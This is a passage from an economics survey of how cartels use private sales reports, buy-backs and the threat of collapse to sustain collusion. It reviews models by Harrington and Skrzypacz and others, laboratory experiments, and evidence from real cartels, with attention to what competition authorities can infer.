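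The paper's evidence from real cartels is thin, and the paper calls it only suggestive. In European cases, it finds a weak tendency for cartels that divided markets by territory to share only rough figures. The isostatic graphite and copper tube cartels did both. But the graphite makers passed around a calculator to add up their sales in Italy, where everyone who entered a figure was presumably selling. The calculator hid each firm's share of that total, whereas the model explains why a firm shouldn't see figures for markets it stays out of, which isn't quite the same. The model would fit better if the members had also divided up the Italian customers, since it can treat a single large buyer as a market.

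Legal caution is another possible reason for sharing only totals. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt it, because these cartels were plainly illegal anyway. But even an illegal cartel can benefit from data sharing that looks lawful. The peroxide producers defended their statistical service as lawful because it gave them no figures for individual competitors, and the carbonless paper producers had Deloitte's totals for official purposes while they secretly exchanged the real figures. Legal caution can't explain the calculator, though, because the graphite makers used it at a meeting that was already illegal.

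Under the theory, the usual argument for openness still holds when cartel members compete for the same customers. A citric acid producer that lost an order often couldn't tell who had taken it, so it needed its rivals' individual sales figures to find out. The lysine producers were in the same position because they had chosen worldwide quotas. If they had accepted Ajinomoto's plan for each firm to concentrate on its own region, they would have had less need for monthly scorecards and might even have used them to find where to cheat.

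## Why a firm might report its sales truthfully when nobody can check

A citric acid or lysine producer that reported selling more than its quota was supposed to buy product from its rivals, who had no reliable way of checking its figures. It could therefore save money by leaving out some sales. In 2011 Harrington and Skrzypacz tried to explain why such a firm might report honestly anyway. Besides citric acid and lysine, they list seven markets in which cartel members compared reported sales with quotas. In several of these, members also compensated one another. In the choline chloride cartel, for example, Akzo Nobel was entitled to 35 percent of the market, UCB to 28 percent and BASF to 15 percent, and the members accepted that a firm exceeding its share should compensate the others.

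Harrington and Skrzypacz argue that firms will report their sales truthfully if a low reported total makes the cartel more likely to collapse. A firm that hides a sale then pays its rivals less but runs a greater risk of losing the cartel's profits. They prove that, under certain conditions, honest reporting is part of an equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs.

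### Why price wars were not enough

An earlier model explains why a cartel would want payments. In *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) assumed that firms could see one another's sales but not prices, and asked whether a cartel could enforce its agreement by starting a price war whenever sales became lopsided.

Suppose two firms charge the same price, and ten customers each choose between them at random. The firms agree to start a price war if either wins more than seven customers. Each firm has a 5.5 percent chance of doing so, which makes the risk of a price war 10.9 percent. Now suppose one firm cuts its price slightly, so that each customer has a 52 percent chance of choosing it. Its chance of winning more than seven customers rises to 7.0 percent, but its rival's falls to 4.2 percent, so the risk of a price war rises only to 11.2 percent.

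For very small price cuts, the two effects cancel exactly. Each firm can therefore cut its price slightly with almost no added risk of a price war, so the agreed price doesn't last. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that, if total demand doesn't depend on price, price wars that hurt every firm equally can't keep the price above the competitive level, no matter how much the firms care about future profits. The firms in Green and Porter's model avoid this problem because overselling lowers a market price that everyone can see, which raises the risk of a price war.

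The result also depends on customers responding gradually to price. If the smallest discount won all ten customers, one firm would have the whole market whenever somebody cheated. That would happen only about 0.2 percent of the time when nobody cheated, so the threat of a price war could deter cheating. The citric acid market may fall between these two cases, since buyers saw little difference between the makers' products.

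The 2007 solution treats a firm that sells too much differently from one that sells too little. Each firm pays a fixed amount for every unit it sells, which the other firms share. No firm can lie about what it owes, because all the firms can see each other's sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz defended the assumption that sales are visible partly by pointing to the accountants in the citric acid cartel, but those accountants saw only anonymous figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz left open why firms would report truthfully, which the 2011 model addresses.

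### The four stages

In the 2011 model, *n* firms with the same unit cost compete month after month. Total demand varies randomly between a known minimum and maximum. Prices affect which firm customers buy from, but not how much they buy in total. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this is realistic for products such as lysine and citric acid, which make up a tiny part of their buyers' costs. A price increase large enough to reduce demand noticeably might also make buyers suspect a cartel.

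Each month has four stages:

1. Every firm secretly sets its price.
2. Every firm learns how much it has sold, but not what its rivals sold or how much customers bought in total.
3. All the firms report their sales at the same time. A firm can report any figure it likes, or none.
4. Every firm makes a payment based on its report. The other firms see the payment and divide it equally.

The firms then either continue the cartel or return to competitive prices for good, as if they drew lots in public with odds that depend on total reported sales. If a firm doesn't report, or doesn't pay what it owes based on its own report, the cartel ends for certain. The argument also works if the firms return to competitive prices only for a time before resuming the cartel.

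If the firms knew total demand, they could easily enforce honest reporting. Suppose they know customers bought 100 tons, but the reports add up to 98. Everyone can tell that somebody lied, though not who, and the threat of ending the cartel whenever this happens is enough to keep patient firms honest. The citric acid producers were close to this situation, since they could compare their reports with their trade association's total. The model deals with the harder case, in which a total of 98 could mean either that somebody hid two tons or that customers bought less.

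### Why no firm wants to undercut the others

In a simple example, three firms make a product that costs $60 a ton to produce and sells for $65 under competition. In many standard models, the competitive price equals cost plus a constant, which here is $5. The cartel makes each firm pay *z* = $2 for every ton of sales it reports, with $1 going to each of the other two firms.

A firm that takes a ton of business from a rival pays $2. It also misses the $1 it would have received if the rival had made the sale. The extra ton therefore costs it $63 instead of $60. With *n* firms, the effective cost of a unit rises by

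*z* + *z*/(*n* − 1) = *zn*/(*n* − 1).

The firms set their prices as if it cost them $63 to make a ton, so they charge $68. None of them wants to undercut this price, just as none would go below $65 under competition. In both cases a firm keeps $5 on an extra ton, which isn't enough to make a further discount worthwhile. A secret discount to a single customer isn't worthwhile either, so Stigler's cheat, who holds the price for small buyers and cuts it for a few big ones, would have nothing to gain.

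The payments cancel out among the firms. A firm that sells exactly a third of the total receives as much as it pays. A firm that sells 40 tons out of 100 pays $80 and receives $60, a net payment of $20, or $3 for every ton above a third. The scheme therefore works like a buy-back with equal quotas. A buy-back at the full cartel price would take away the whole profit on an extra ton, which is $8 in this example, but this scheme doesn't have to.

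In an average month the firms sell 100 tons between them and earn $3 more per ton than under competition, which comes to an extra $100 per firm. If sales were public, they could keep all of it.

### Why no firm wants to hide sales

When only the firm itself knows its sales, it can save $2 by leaving a ton out of its report. The cartel offsets this by making its own collapse more likely when the reported total is low. Call the reported total *m* and the highest possible demand *M*, and let δ be the value today of a dollar received next month. The chance φ that the cartel ends is

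φ(*m*) = β(1 − δ)(*M* − *m*) if *m* is at most *M*,

φ(*m*) = (1 − δ)^ω if *m* is above *M*.

The number β determines how quickly the risk rises as the total falls, and ω is a number between 0 and 1. If *V* is what membership is worth to a firm and *V*ₙ is what it would earn by competing from now on, the firm has no reason to hide a unit when

δ(*V* − *V*ₙ) × [expected value of φ(*m* − 1) − φ(*m*)] ≥ *z*.

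The left side is the expected loss from making collapse more likely, and the right side is the payment saved.

Suppose total demand is equally likely to be any whole number of tons from 80 to 120, and δ is 0.99. The smallest β that satisfies the condition is then about 0.034. The chance of collapse is zero if the firms report 120 tons, 0.67 percent if they report 100, and 1.35 percent if they report 80, so each ton below 120 adds 0.0337 percentage points. Being in the cartel is worth $6,000 more to a firm than competing, or $5,940 after discounting by a month. A firm that hides a ton saves $2 but also loses $2 on average, which is 0.0337 percent of $5,940, so it gains nothing by lying. If the cartel makes the risk rise slightly faster, the firm loses money by lying.

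The risk rises by the same amount with each ton hidden, so hiding ten tons is no better than hiding one. What the firm knows about its rivals' sales makes no difference either. By this logic, Roche could not have profited from hiding sales in the citric acid cartel, even though it saw the others' reports before adding its own. A firm that has secretly cut its price and sold too much also does best to report all its sales.

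A firm also has no reason to report sales it didn't make in order to lower the risk of collapse. It would pay $2 for each invented ton. If total demand is already 120, an invented ton would also make the reported total impossible, and with ω at one half, the chance of collapse would rise from zero to 10 percent. The firm can't rule out that demand is 120, because it sees only its own sales.

A firm also gains nothing by reporting its sales and then withholding the payment, because that ends the cartel for certain. It would do better to report no sales, which only makes a collapse more likely, and even reporting no sales is no better for the firm than telling the truth.

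The firms never find out whether anyone lied, or who did. They are deterred from lying because a liar would lose the cartel's profits along with everyone else.

### What honesty costs the cartel

Demand is nearly always below its maximum, so the cartel runs some risk of collapse almost every month, even though every firm tells the truth. In the example, the risk averages 0.67 percent a month, and the cartel lasts an average of about 12 years. This risk reduces each firm's expected gain from $100 a month to $60. As in Green and Porter's model, the firms can work out that weak demand caused a low total, but if they excused it, each would be free to hide sales.

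Firms that care more about the future can't avoid this cost. A smaller risk of collapse is enough to keep them honest, but a collapse also costs them more, and the expected loss remains $40. With μ as average demand, the share of the gain that the cartel loses is

(*n* − 1)(*M* − μ)/μ,

or 2 × 20/100 = 40 percent in the example. The payment *z* does not appear in the formula, because a larger payment raises the cartel price and the temptation to lie in the same proportion.

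The cartel can work only if it loses less than all of its gain, which means that

μ/(*M* − μ) > *n* − 1.

With three firms, this inequality is 5 > 2. The table shows the results when more firms share the same market and the cartel sets *z* so that the price still rises by $3.

| Firms | Payment per ton (*z*) | Monthly gain per firm, public sales | Monthly gain per firm, self-reports | Share lost (percent) | Average life of the cartel (years) |
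|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.50 | $150 | $120 | 20 | 33 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $100 | $60 | 40 | 12 |
| 4 | $2.25 | $75 | $30 | 60 | 5.5 |
| 5 | $2.40 | $60 | $12 | 80 | 2 |
| 6 | $2.50 | $50 | $0 | 100 | – |

In a larger cartel, each firm has less to lose if the cartel collapses, and it saves slightly more by hiding a ton of sales. Keeping firms honest therefore requires a greater risk of collapse, and with six firms that risk cancels the whole gain from colluding.

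When every level of demand is equally likely, the maximum must be less than *n*/(*n* − 2) times the minimum, where *n* is the number of firms. For three firms the maximum must be less than three times the minimum, for four less than twice, and for five less than 1.67 times. Two firms need only a minimum above zero. Harrington and Skrzypacz consider these limits reasonable for the commodities that cartels usually sell. The limits apply only to unexpected changes in demand, since firms can allow for growth and the business cycle when they judge a total.

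That is a good argument that such a cartel is possible, but it doesn't show that the cartel would gain much. The citric acid and lysine cartels each had five members. Under the assumptions in the table, a cartel of that size loses four-fifths of its gain if demand can vary by 20 percent either way, and one-fifth if it can vary by 5 percent. Both cartels would have needed fairly precise demand forecasts to keep most of their gain while reporting honestly.

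The requirement is also stricter if firms don't pass on a cost increase to their customers in full. The general condition multiplies *n* − 1 by the ratio of the rise in effective cost to the resulting rise in price. If the $3 in the example raised the price by only $1.50, the condition would be 5 > 4. The cartel could still work, but its initial gain would be half as large, and it would lose 80 percent of that.

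When some firms are outside the cartel, its sales depend on its prices even if customers buy the same total amount at any price, because they can buy from the outsiders instead. Harrington and Skrzypacz note that this could help the members, who could then infer something about one another's prices from their total sales. But outsiders also make that total harder to predict. An unexpected fall, like the 14 percent by which the vitamin C producers cut their 1995 estimate for Europe, looks much like underreporting.

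### When demand varies too much

Harrington and Skrzypacz give two examples of what may happen when demand varies too much for their main scheme. In the first, two firms face demand that can be very high but has a good chance of being at its minimum. If the minimum is 80 tons, each firm gets a quota of half that, or 40 tons. When one firm reports selling less than its quota, the other pays it for the shortfall.

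If firm B sells 35 tons, it is owed a payment for five. It could report 30 and claim a payment for ten. But if demand was at its minimum of 80 tons, firm A sold 45, and the two reports add up to only 75. Both firms then know that somebody lied, and they end the cartel. When B writes its report, it doesn't know whether demand was at its minimum. If minimum demand is likely enough, B does better to tell the truth.

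Honest reports always add up to at least 80 tons, so the firms never have to carry out the threat. They also don't need to know how high demand can go. This makes the scheme cheaper than the main one, but it works only if the firms are sure of the minimum and if demand is often that low. The quotas are fixed tonnages, as in the lysine cartel, not market shares.

The second example is less encouraging for cartels. Customers buy zero, one or two units in total, and Harrington and Skrzypacz calculate the most that firms could earn under any scheme in which all firms behave alike and report every period. Collusion is possible if two is likely enough to satisfy the condition on demand, which for two firms means that customers are more likely to buy two units than none. If zero is likely enough to violate the condition, no such scheme can raise the price.

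They conclude that any cartel in this position probably needs both parts of their scheme: payments based on reported sales to prevent undercutting, and some punishment for a low total to prevent underreporting. They proved this conjecture only for a very simple case in which customers buy at most one unit. It also concerns only payments that rise with a firm's own reported sales. *The Current State of the Theory of Collusion* (Harrington, 2015) describes a later scheme by Chan and Zhang in which a firm's payment doesn't depend on its own sales report.

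### Proving a sale and proving its absence

The model focuses mainly on preventing underreporting because a cartel has simpler ways to prevent overreporting. If a firm claims to have sold 40 tons, the others can ask for invoices or for a list of customers to call. A firm that sold only 35 would have to forge documents or persuade a customer to lie.

None of this works against a firm that sold 40 tons and reports 35. It can produce genuine invoices for 35 tons, which every customer on its list will confirm, and leave out the rest. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out in a footnote that a firm can prove it made a sale but has no document to prove it didn't make another.

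In the audit that the lysine producers argued about, Ajinomoto and Kyowa could have used invoices to answer Sewon's suspicion that they had exaggerated their past sales. Once the quotas and buy-backs were in place, firms had a reason to understate their sales instead, and an auditor would have had to look for invoices that a firm had hidden.

To catch underreporting, rivals need a figure that covers all of a firm's sales and that the firm can't change. Japan's export statistics came close to this for Takeda's vitamin B2, and raw sugar purchases came close for a refiner's output. Neither figure proved that a particular sale hadn't happened, but both limited how much a firm could plausibly have left out.

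### How well the model fits the cartels

The citric acid, lysine and vitamin producers followed much of the scheme in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, including the private sales reports and the purchases by firms that had sold too much. Those purchases worked like the payments in the model as long as the price was above cost.

The rule for ending the cartel is much harder to find in the records. Harrington and Skrzypacz acknowledge that members seem to have rarely discussed it. Even the steel agreement of 1926, which set out the fines in detail, didn't specify what would happen if a country refused to pay. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that every cartel has an unspoken understanding that it may end if a member refuses to pay or submits a report nobody can believe.

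That assumption is plausible, but the model requires a more exact one. Its firms stay honest because every missing ton adds to the risk, even when all the reports are believable and everyone has paid. They also have to agree on how fast the risk rises without discussing it. Harrington later made a related criticism of the whole field, that theory describes which collusive arrangements are stable but not when firms can coordinate on one.

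Some cartels were also more forgiving than the model allows. Haarmann & Reimer took about a year to complete most of the citric acid purchase it owed ADM, and the cartel continued. Sewon stopped reporting its lysine sales in early 1995, which would end the cartel at once in the model, but the others kept fixing prices with it. The vitamin C cartel came under strain when its members sold less than planned, which fits the model better. But the members knew that Chinese exports were the cause, so they weren't reacting to the possibility that one of them had lied about its sales.

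Long periods without a price war are consistent with the model. In its example with three firms, the cartel lasts 12 years on average, and the vitamin A cartel, which also had three producers, lasted more than nine.

The delays in payment are less of a problem. Harrington and Skrzypacz argue that if firms report monthly but pay only at the end of the year, each ton still adds the same amount to a firm's eventual bill, discounted for the wait. Their result also holds, with a modified condition on demand, if firms report less often. They are less sure why cartels chose to wait. One reason may be that payments partly cancel over a year, leaving fewer suspicious transactions. A firm that is ten tons over in March and ten under in April owes nothing for the two months together. Another may be that total sales over a longer period have a high enough minimum to allow a scheme without price wars,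 like the one in their first example.

The firms in the model are identical, but quotas in the citric acid cartel ranged from 5 to 32 percent. A small firm saves as much as a large one by hiding a ton but has less to lose if the cartel collapses. Suppose one firm in the three-firm example had only 10 percent of the market, and the payment and the risk of collapse stayed the same. Hiding a ton would still save it $2, but the added risk would cost it only about 60 cents. To keep it honest, the cartel would have to make collapse more likely or charge small firms less. Cheil, the smallest lysine producer, admitted understating its sales, but Ajinomoto, the largest, also seems to have hidden some, so size can't be the whole explanation.

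The model also leaves out audits. Harrington and Skrzypacz reply that independent verification was not typical and that they know of no independent auditor in a purely American cartel. (The Sugar Institute did hire one, but to check warehouse stocks, not sales.) They add that even an auditor sees sales imperfectly, since firms can hide them. The temptation to underreport is what limits the cartel in their model, so any extra information about sales should help the cartel. They leave open how a cartel would best combine audits with self-reports. The omission is less serious for citric acid and lysine than they thought, because no auditor checked the members' reports to either cartel.

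The model's most direct conflict with the evidence is that no firm lies in it, whereas some firms in actual cartels did. Harrington and Skrzypacz describe the deceptions in the lysine cartel as isolated and the agreement as largely successful. For carbonless paper, they cite the European Commission's finding that the sales figures exchanged at a cartel meeting matched the firms' real sales. This is better evidence of honesty than a table of reports that agree with the quotas, but it covers only one meeting, and the paper producers also had Deloitte's totals for comparison.

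The lysine cases may show that the model is too precise about small omissions. In the model, even one unreported ton makes collapse slightly more likely, but the producers could hardly have reacted to an omission as small as Cheil's. If they overlooked small gaps and worried only about large ones, a firm could safely hide only a small amount of its sales.

The sorbate producers are harder to reconcile with the model. When Hoechst found that the Japanese firms were leaving out sales, it bargained for a larger quota instead of ending the cartel. The Japanese producers had also stopped penalising one another for overselling in the early 1980s, so they weren't hiding sales to avoid those payments. They may have wanted to keep their quotas or avoid accusations at the next meeting. The model leaves out such motives, so a cartel that made the risk of collapse just large enough to offset the payment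 might still receive false reports.

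## Whether exchanging reports raises prices: further models, experiments and large samples

Harrington and Skrzypacz showed that firms could run a cartel using sales reports that nobody can check. They didn't show that the same firms would earn less without the reports. This matters when a competition authority finds firms exchanging sales figures but has no evidence that they agreed on prices. If the exchange doesn't help the firms raise prices, the authority can leave it alone.

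### Reports that have to match

In 2016 the economists Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna found conditions under which firms do earn more by exchanging reports, even if a report costs nothing and nobody can verify it. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) explains the idea for a market with two firms. When the firms charge similar prices, their sales tend to rise and fall together. If one undercuts the other, their sales move together less. Neither firm can notice this from its own sales alone, but both can if they compare figures.

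Suppose two firms, A and B, each have good and bad months equally often when both charge the agreed price. They have the same kind of month 90 percent of the time, because the same swings in demand affect both. If A secretly cuts its price, it has a good month 80 percent of the time and B only 30 percent, and A's result no longer helps predict B's. At the end of each month, the firms simultaneously report which kind of month they had. If the reports differ, they return to competitive prices permanently.

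A firm that has kept to the agreed price does best by telling the truth. After a good month, it knows that its rival probably had one too, so "good" is the report most likely to match. If A has cut its price, it knows that B probably had a bad month, so its best report is "bad", whatever it sold. But B still has a good month 30 percent of the time, and then the reports differ. Cheating therefore raises the risk of collapse from 10 percent to 30 percent, even if the cheat sends its best report.

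If the cartel earns each firm an extra $60,000 a month and lasts ten months on average, membership is worth about $600,000, ignoring interest. The added risk costs the cheat $120,000, so a secret price cut pays only if it earns more than that. Without reports, each firm could judge only from its own sales. If either started a price war after every bad month, the cartel would have a 55 percent chance of collapsing each month even if nobody cheated. Membership would then be worth only about $110,000, and the fear of losing it would deter only small price cuts. A milder rule would cause fewer false alarms but also deter less.

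Firms in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model have a reason to hide sales because they pay for every ton they report. Awaya and Krishna's firms pay each other nothing, so they have no reason to hide a good month. Only the threat of collapse deters them from cheating, which means that the cartel sometimes collapses by accident. The one in the example does so after ten months on average.

The scheme depends on honest firms' sales moving closely together. That is plausible when firms fill many small orders, but much less so when a single contract can change a firm's sales for the year. The scheme also doesn't match the citric acid and lysine cartels, which planned buy-backs when sales diverged. Their monthly comparisons could still have discouraged cheating in the way Awaya and Krishna describe, since a firm that undercut the others had to guess what they would report.

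### Paying for a rival's bad month

*Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) keeps the payments but changes the trigger, so that a firm pays when the other members report low profits. Its own sales report doesn't affect how much it pays, so it saves nothing by hiding sales.

Suppose three firms each have a profit target of $100,000 a month, which they would just reach if all kept to the agreement. Firm A cuts its price and earns an extra $40,000, while B and C each lose $30,000. If A has to pay a dollar for every dollar by which B and C miss their targets, it owes $60,000 and would have done better not to cheat. Chan and Zhang argue that this holds whenever the agreement maximises the group's profit, because cheating then costs the other members more than it earns the cheat.

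A owes nothing for profits that a rival loses above its target. If B would have earned $130,000 in a strong month and A's price cut reduces that to $100,000, A pays nothing. This limit makes the scheme less costly to run, but it also lets some price cuts go unpunished. Chan and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, the remaining payments can still be enough to deter cheating, and that the cartel earns close to a monopoly's profit if demand varies little. The firms in their model don't need to know one another's costs, and total demand may depend on price, whereas Harrington and Skrzypacz's main result allows almost no such dependence.

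Chan and Zhang find their scheme broadly consistent with the buy-backs in the citric acid cartel. But when quotas are set as market shares, a firm can exceed its quota only if another falls short, so the buy-backs fit either kind of scheme. The citric acid rules also let a firm pay less by underreporting its sales, a temptation that Chan and Zhang's scheme removes.

### Early reports and late statistics

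In all three models, nobody ever learns the true sales figures. In some real cartels, reliable figures arrived about a year late. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, asks why firms would exchange unverifiable figures every month if they would later get reliable ones.

He answers that a cartel can deter lying more cheaply than it can deter undercutting. Once the true figures appear, every firm can see whether anyone lied. The threat of a price war is enough to prevent lying, and since nobody lies, the firms never have to carry it out. Secret price cuts are harder to deter because even accurate sales figures may not show whether a firm cut its price or demand shifted by chance. To deter price cuts using sales figures alone, firms may have to fight some price wars when nobody has cheated.

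Because the firms can trust the early reports, they can correct an imbalance right away. A firm that has sold too much briefly gives up some sales so the others can catch up, without any payments between them. Without the reports, the imbalance would go unnoticed until the official figures came out, and the firms would have to rely more on price wars. Spector proves that, in some markets, firms can keep prices close to the monopoly level at all times only if they exchange early reports. He concludes that competition authorities should be wary of such exchanges even when they find no other contact between the firms. He concedes that his main example relies on an unusual pattern of demand, in which customers sometimes all prefer one firm and sometimes buy nothing at all.

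The citric acid cartel and the cartels for vitamins A and E made similar corrections during the year. Spector treats the Swiss audit in the citric acid case as a check on the members' reports, although the accountants saw only anonymous figures. His argument can still hold, because he notes that it is enough for total market sales to become public later. The sorbate cartel is a bigger problem for him, as it was for Harrington and Skrzypacz, because its members responded to exposed lies by haggling over quotas, not by starting a price war.

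### One chat against full sales figures

Cartel members usually discuss what they will charge and learn what their rivals have sold at the same meetings, so case records can't separate the effects of the two. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, separated them in a laboratory. In their main experiment, 300 students in Hamburg played in groups of three firms that could each sell in three markets. Economic theory predicts a price of 20 under competition and 38 under a perfect cartel.

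The game lasted 20 rounds. After each round, players in some groups saw how much each rival had sold in every market, while the others saw only their own sales and the total. Some groups could also chat for three minutes after the tenth round. These are the average prices in the last ten rounds:

| | Players saw only totals | Players saw each rival's sales |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 21.8 | 23.7 |
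| One chat | 33.8 | 34.1 |

A single chat raised prices by about two-thirds of the gap between the competitive price and the cartel price. Individual sales figures raised them by about a tenth of the gap, which could be due to chance. In a version with 117 students and four markets, the figures had a statistically significant effect only in groups that couldn't chat. Freitag and colleagues found that chats raised prices mainly when all three players explicitly agreed to a plan.

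Players who saw only totals could still detect cheating, so the experiment doesn't show that monitoring hardly matters. They knew the exact output in each market and noticed at once if somebody broke the agreement, although they couldn't tell who. A lysine producer that lost an order before the scorecards existed might not have known whether anyone had cheated. The computer also supplied all the figures in the experiment, so nobody could lie about them.

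Competition authorities are generally more tolerant of firms exchanging totals than individual figures. According to *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020), they reason that collusion is difficult if nobody can tell which firm cut its price. Experiments give mixed support for this. In the four-market version of the Hamburg experiment, individual figures raised prices only when players couldn't chat. *Firm-specific information and explicit collusion in experimental oligopolies* (Gomez-Martinez, Onderstal and Sonnemans, 2016) found instead that individual figures made cartels more stable if players could communicate, but made markets very competitive if they couldn't. One explanation is that players who can't talk copy the rival that earned the most, which is usually the one that produced the most.

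In those experiments, players could not choose what others saw. Kopányi and Kopányi-Peuker (2015), in *Endogenous information disclosure in experimental oligopolies*, let players decide whether to share information. Players produced significantly less when they shared, which raises the price. When they refused to share, they produced more than players in markets where sharing was impossible. Sharing individual figures rather than totals made no significant difference to the outcome. Players used sharing to show that they wanted to collude, so the lower output may have come from that intention rather than from the information. The same problem arises with real firms, because those that agree to report may be the ones that already mean to cooperate.

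### Talking under the threat of a fine

*Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2020) describes a price-setting experiment in Potsdam and Berlin with 269 participants in 73 markets. Three firms set prices for at least 25 rounds, and from the second round on they could chat for a minute before each round. The competitive price was 3, and the price that maximised joint profit was 9.

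In 23 of the markets, the players could say anything without risk, and they charged almost exactly 9. In the other 50, a fourth participant played the competition authority. The authority investigated in a random 10 percent of rounds and whenever a firm confessed. It could then read the chats and impose fines. Fewer of these markets reached the cartel price, and players were less open about fixing prices. Andres and colleagues estimate that the more guarded talk accounted for about a fifth of the effect of sanctions on prices. The rest came through other channels, such as the risk of a fine.

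The result for the markets without sanctions agrees with earlier experiments on unrestricted talk, including one that David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn published in 2014. Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren (2025) also let players discuss prices at the risk of a fine, and compared different ways of calculating the fine. Players in the Potsdam study saw one another's prices after every round and did not need sales reports, so the study shows how much firms can achieve by talking when nobody can cheat in secret.

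### Experiments with hidden cheating

A 1998 experiment by Douglas Davis and Charles Holt came closer to Stigler's problem. According to Freitag and colleagues, its players could give secret discounts, and prices and profits were higher when players received sales figures afterwards. From these figures, players could partly work out who had given a discount, which they couldn't otherwise have known.

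Bao and colleagues tested the reasoning behind Awaya and Krishna's model on 144 students in Konstanz and included 136 of them in the analysis. Pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round, the computer showed both players a signal of each player's choice, and each signal was wrong 20 percent of the time. In half the sessions, the two signals always matched if the players had made the same choice, so a cooperating player who saw a mismatch could be certain that the other had defected. If only one had defected, the signals differed 68 percent of the time.

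In theory, players could sustain cooperation in the sessions with linked signals but not in the others, where signal errors were independent. More than half of the players with linked signals used the comparison, yet cooperation was no higher than in the other sessions. Most of those who used it stopped cooperating for good after the first mismatch, which set off many punishments. Players with independent signals, who could never be sure of a defection, tended to overlook bad signals and keep cooperating. The sugar refiners were similarly lenient when they couldn't tell whether a rival had cheated or a broker had acted without permission.

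Both players saw both signals, so the experiment corresponds to a cartel in which every report is true. The registered plan, *Exchanging Private Information to Sustain Cooperation in Noisy, Indefinitely Repeated Interactions* (2020), also included sessions in which each player would see a private signal. Players could report their signals to each other in only some of these sessions. Comparing the sessions with and without reporting would measure its effect, but the 2024 paper covers only the sessions with public signals.

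Sharing information may matter only when the temptation to cheat is strong. In another set of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, *Private Monitoring Revisited* compared players who shared the same imperfect signals with players who each saw their own. Shared signals increased cooperation only when cooperating cost a lot and brought little benefit. If the same is true of cartels, sales reports should help most where a secret discount wins a lot of business and the cartel price isn't far above the competitive one.

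Hidden actions also seem to make repeated talk more important. In Dvorak and Fehrler's *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, communication helped players whether they saw each other's actions exactly or only through noisy signals. But Bao and colleagues report that, with noisy signals, cooperation in that study started high after a conversation, then fell steadily. In the Hamburg experiment, where players saw exact output, a single chat kept prices high until the last two rounds. The games differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests one reason why cartels with private prices met every quarter instead of agreeing just once.

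### From students to firms

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, who earned on average between €16 and €37 for a session of one to two and a half hours. The executives in the lysine cartel managed sales worth millions and risked prison. It isn't obvious which way this difference biases the results. Executives have more to gain from a cartel and more time to negotiate, but students decide alone and don't have to control brokers or a sales department.

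None of these experiments reproduced the citric acid and lysine producers' system, which is a more serious limitation. No player had to report its own sales, with the chance to lie, and then compensate a rival if it had sold too much. The experiments give good evidence that talking about prices raises them, and weaker evidence that information about past sales adds to the effect. They don't measure how honestly people report their sales when telling the truth would cost them money.

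### What a sample of 41 cartels can show

Economists who study real cartels can compare many of them, but mostly only those that an authority caught, whereas experimenters can also observe cartels that fail or escape detection. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, examined 41 international cartels that the European Commission had fined for conduct in the 1990s or 2000s. Twenty-three had five members or fewer. Nine were vitamin cartels that shared information in similar ways, so the sample contains at most 33 separate systems for sharing information.

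In an earlier study, Levenstein and Suslow had found that cartels with a sophisticated internal organisation were more likely to last, all else equal. Several features of such an organisation involve sharing information. In most of the 41 cartels, senior executives made the original bargain and met two or three times a year to revise it, while lower-ranking managers communicated more often and checked that firms complied. In 1996, for example, senior executives of firms that made monochloroacetic acid, an industrial chemical, met to discuss market shares and whether any firm deserved compensation. They would have left the details of any payment to a later meeting of junior staff.

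Levenstein and Suslow think that firms share sales data mainly to avoid the price wars that the firms in Green and Porter's model can't escape. They also mention Olivier Compte's theoretical objection that more frequent information could weaken a cartel, because a cheat sees sooner how well its price cuts are working and can adjust them. Sugaya and Wolitzky make a related argument for keeping sales figures private.

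Their finding on organisation doesn't isolate the effect of sales reports or buy-backs. A well-organised cartel also has regular meetings, several levels of managers and people who know one another. The chairman of a committee in the European cement cartel, complaining about poor attendance, said that close personal contacts were probably the greatest benefit of membership. If he was right, the meetings where firms compared sales might have helped even without the figures.

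Chan and Zhang list eight of the about 20 cartels in Harrington's survey, counting the vitamins as one, as having used some form of compensation: those for citric acid, lysine, most vitamins, sorbates, zinc phosphate, organic peroxides, choline chloride and sodium gluconate. Their practices differed widely. The citric acid producers made several compensating purchases, the European Commission recorded none in the lysine cartel, and the Japanese sorbate producers had given up penalties among themselves by the early 1980s. A study that records only whether a cartel had a compensation scheme would treat all three alike.

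Studies of why cartels break down face a similar difficulty, because a price war isn't always a response to cheating. Levenstein and Suslow point out that firms also cut prices openly to demand a bigger share. In 1908 a representative of the German bromine cartel told Dow Chemical in St. Louis that the cartel would sell bromine products in the United States at half the going price unless Dow accepted its terms. More accurate sales reports can't prevent this kind of price war, because the price cuts aren't secret.

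### Why longer life is not proof

Even if cartels with sales reports last longer, the reports may not be the reason. A comparison could also hide a real effect. Suppose reports add two years to the life of any cartel, and that without them a cartel lasts eight years in a stable market and three in an unstable one. If only firms in unstable markets expect enough cheating to set up a reporting system, cartels with reports will last five years and those without will last eight. A researcher who didn't know how stable each market was could conclude that reports shorten a cartel's life.

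The bias could also exaggerate the effect of reports. If only firms in stable markets trust one another enough to share their figures, cartels with reports will last ten years and the others three, a difference of seven years, although the true effect is still two. A cartel that survives also has more time to add procedures. The peroxide producers, for example, gave Fides the job of monitoring their quotas four years after their contract took effect.

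When authorities catch a cartel, its end date may depend more on the investigation than on the strength of the agreement. The lysine producers were still fixing prices when the FBI searched their offices. Monthly reports may make a cartel's members less likely to fall out and still shorten its life, because they create evidence.

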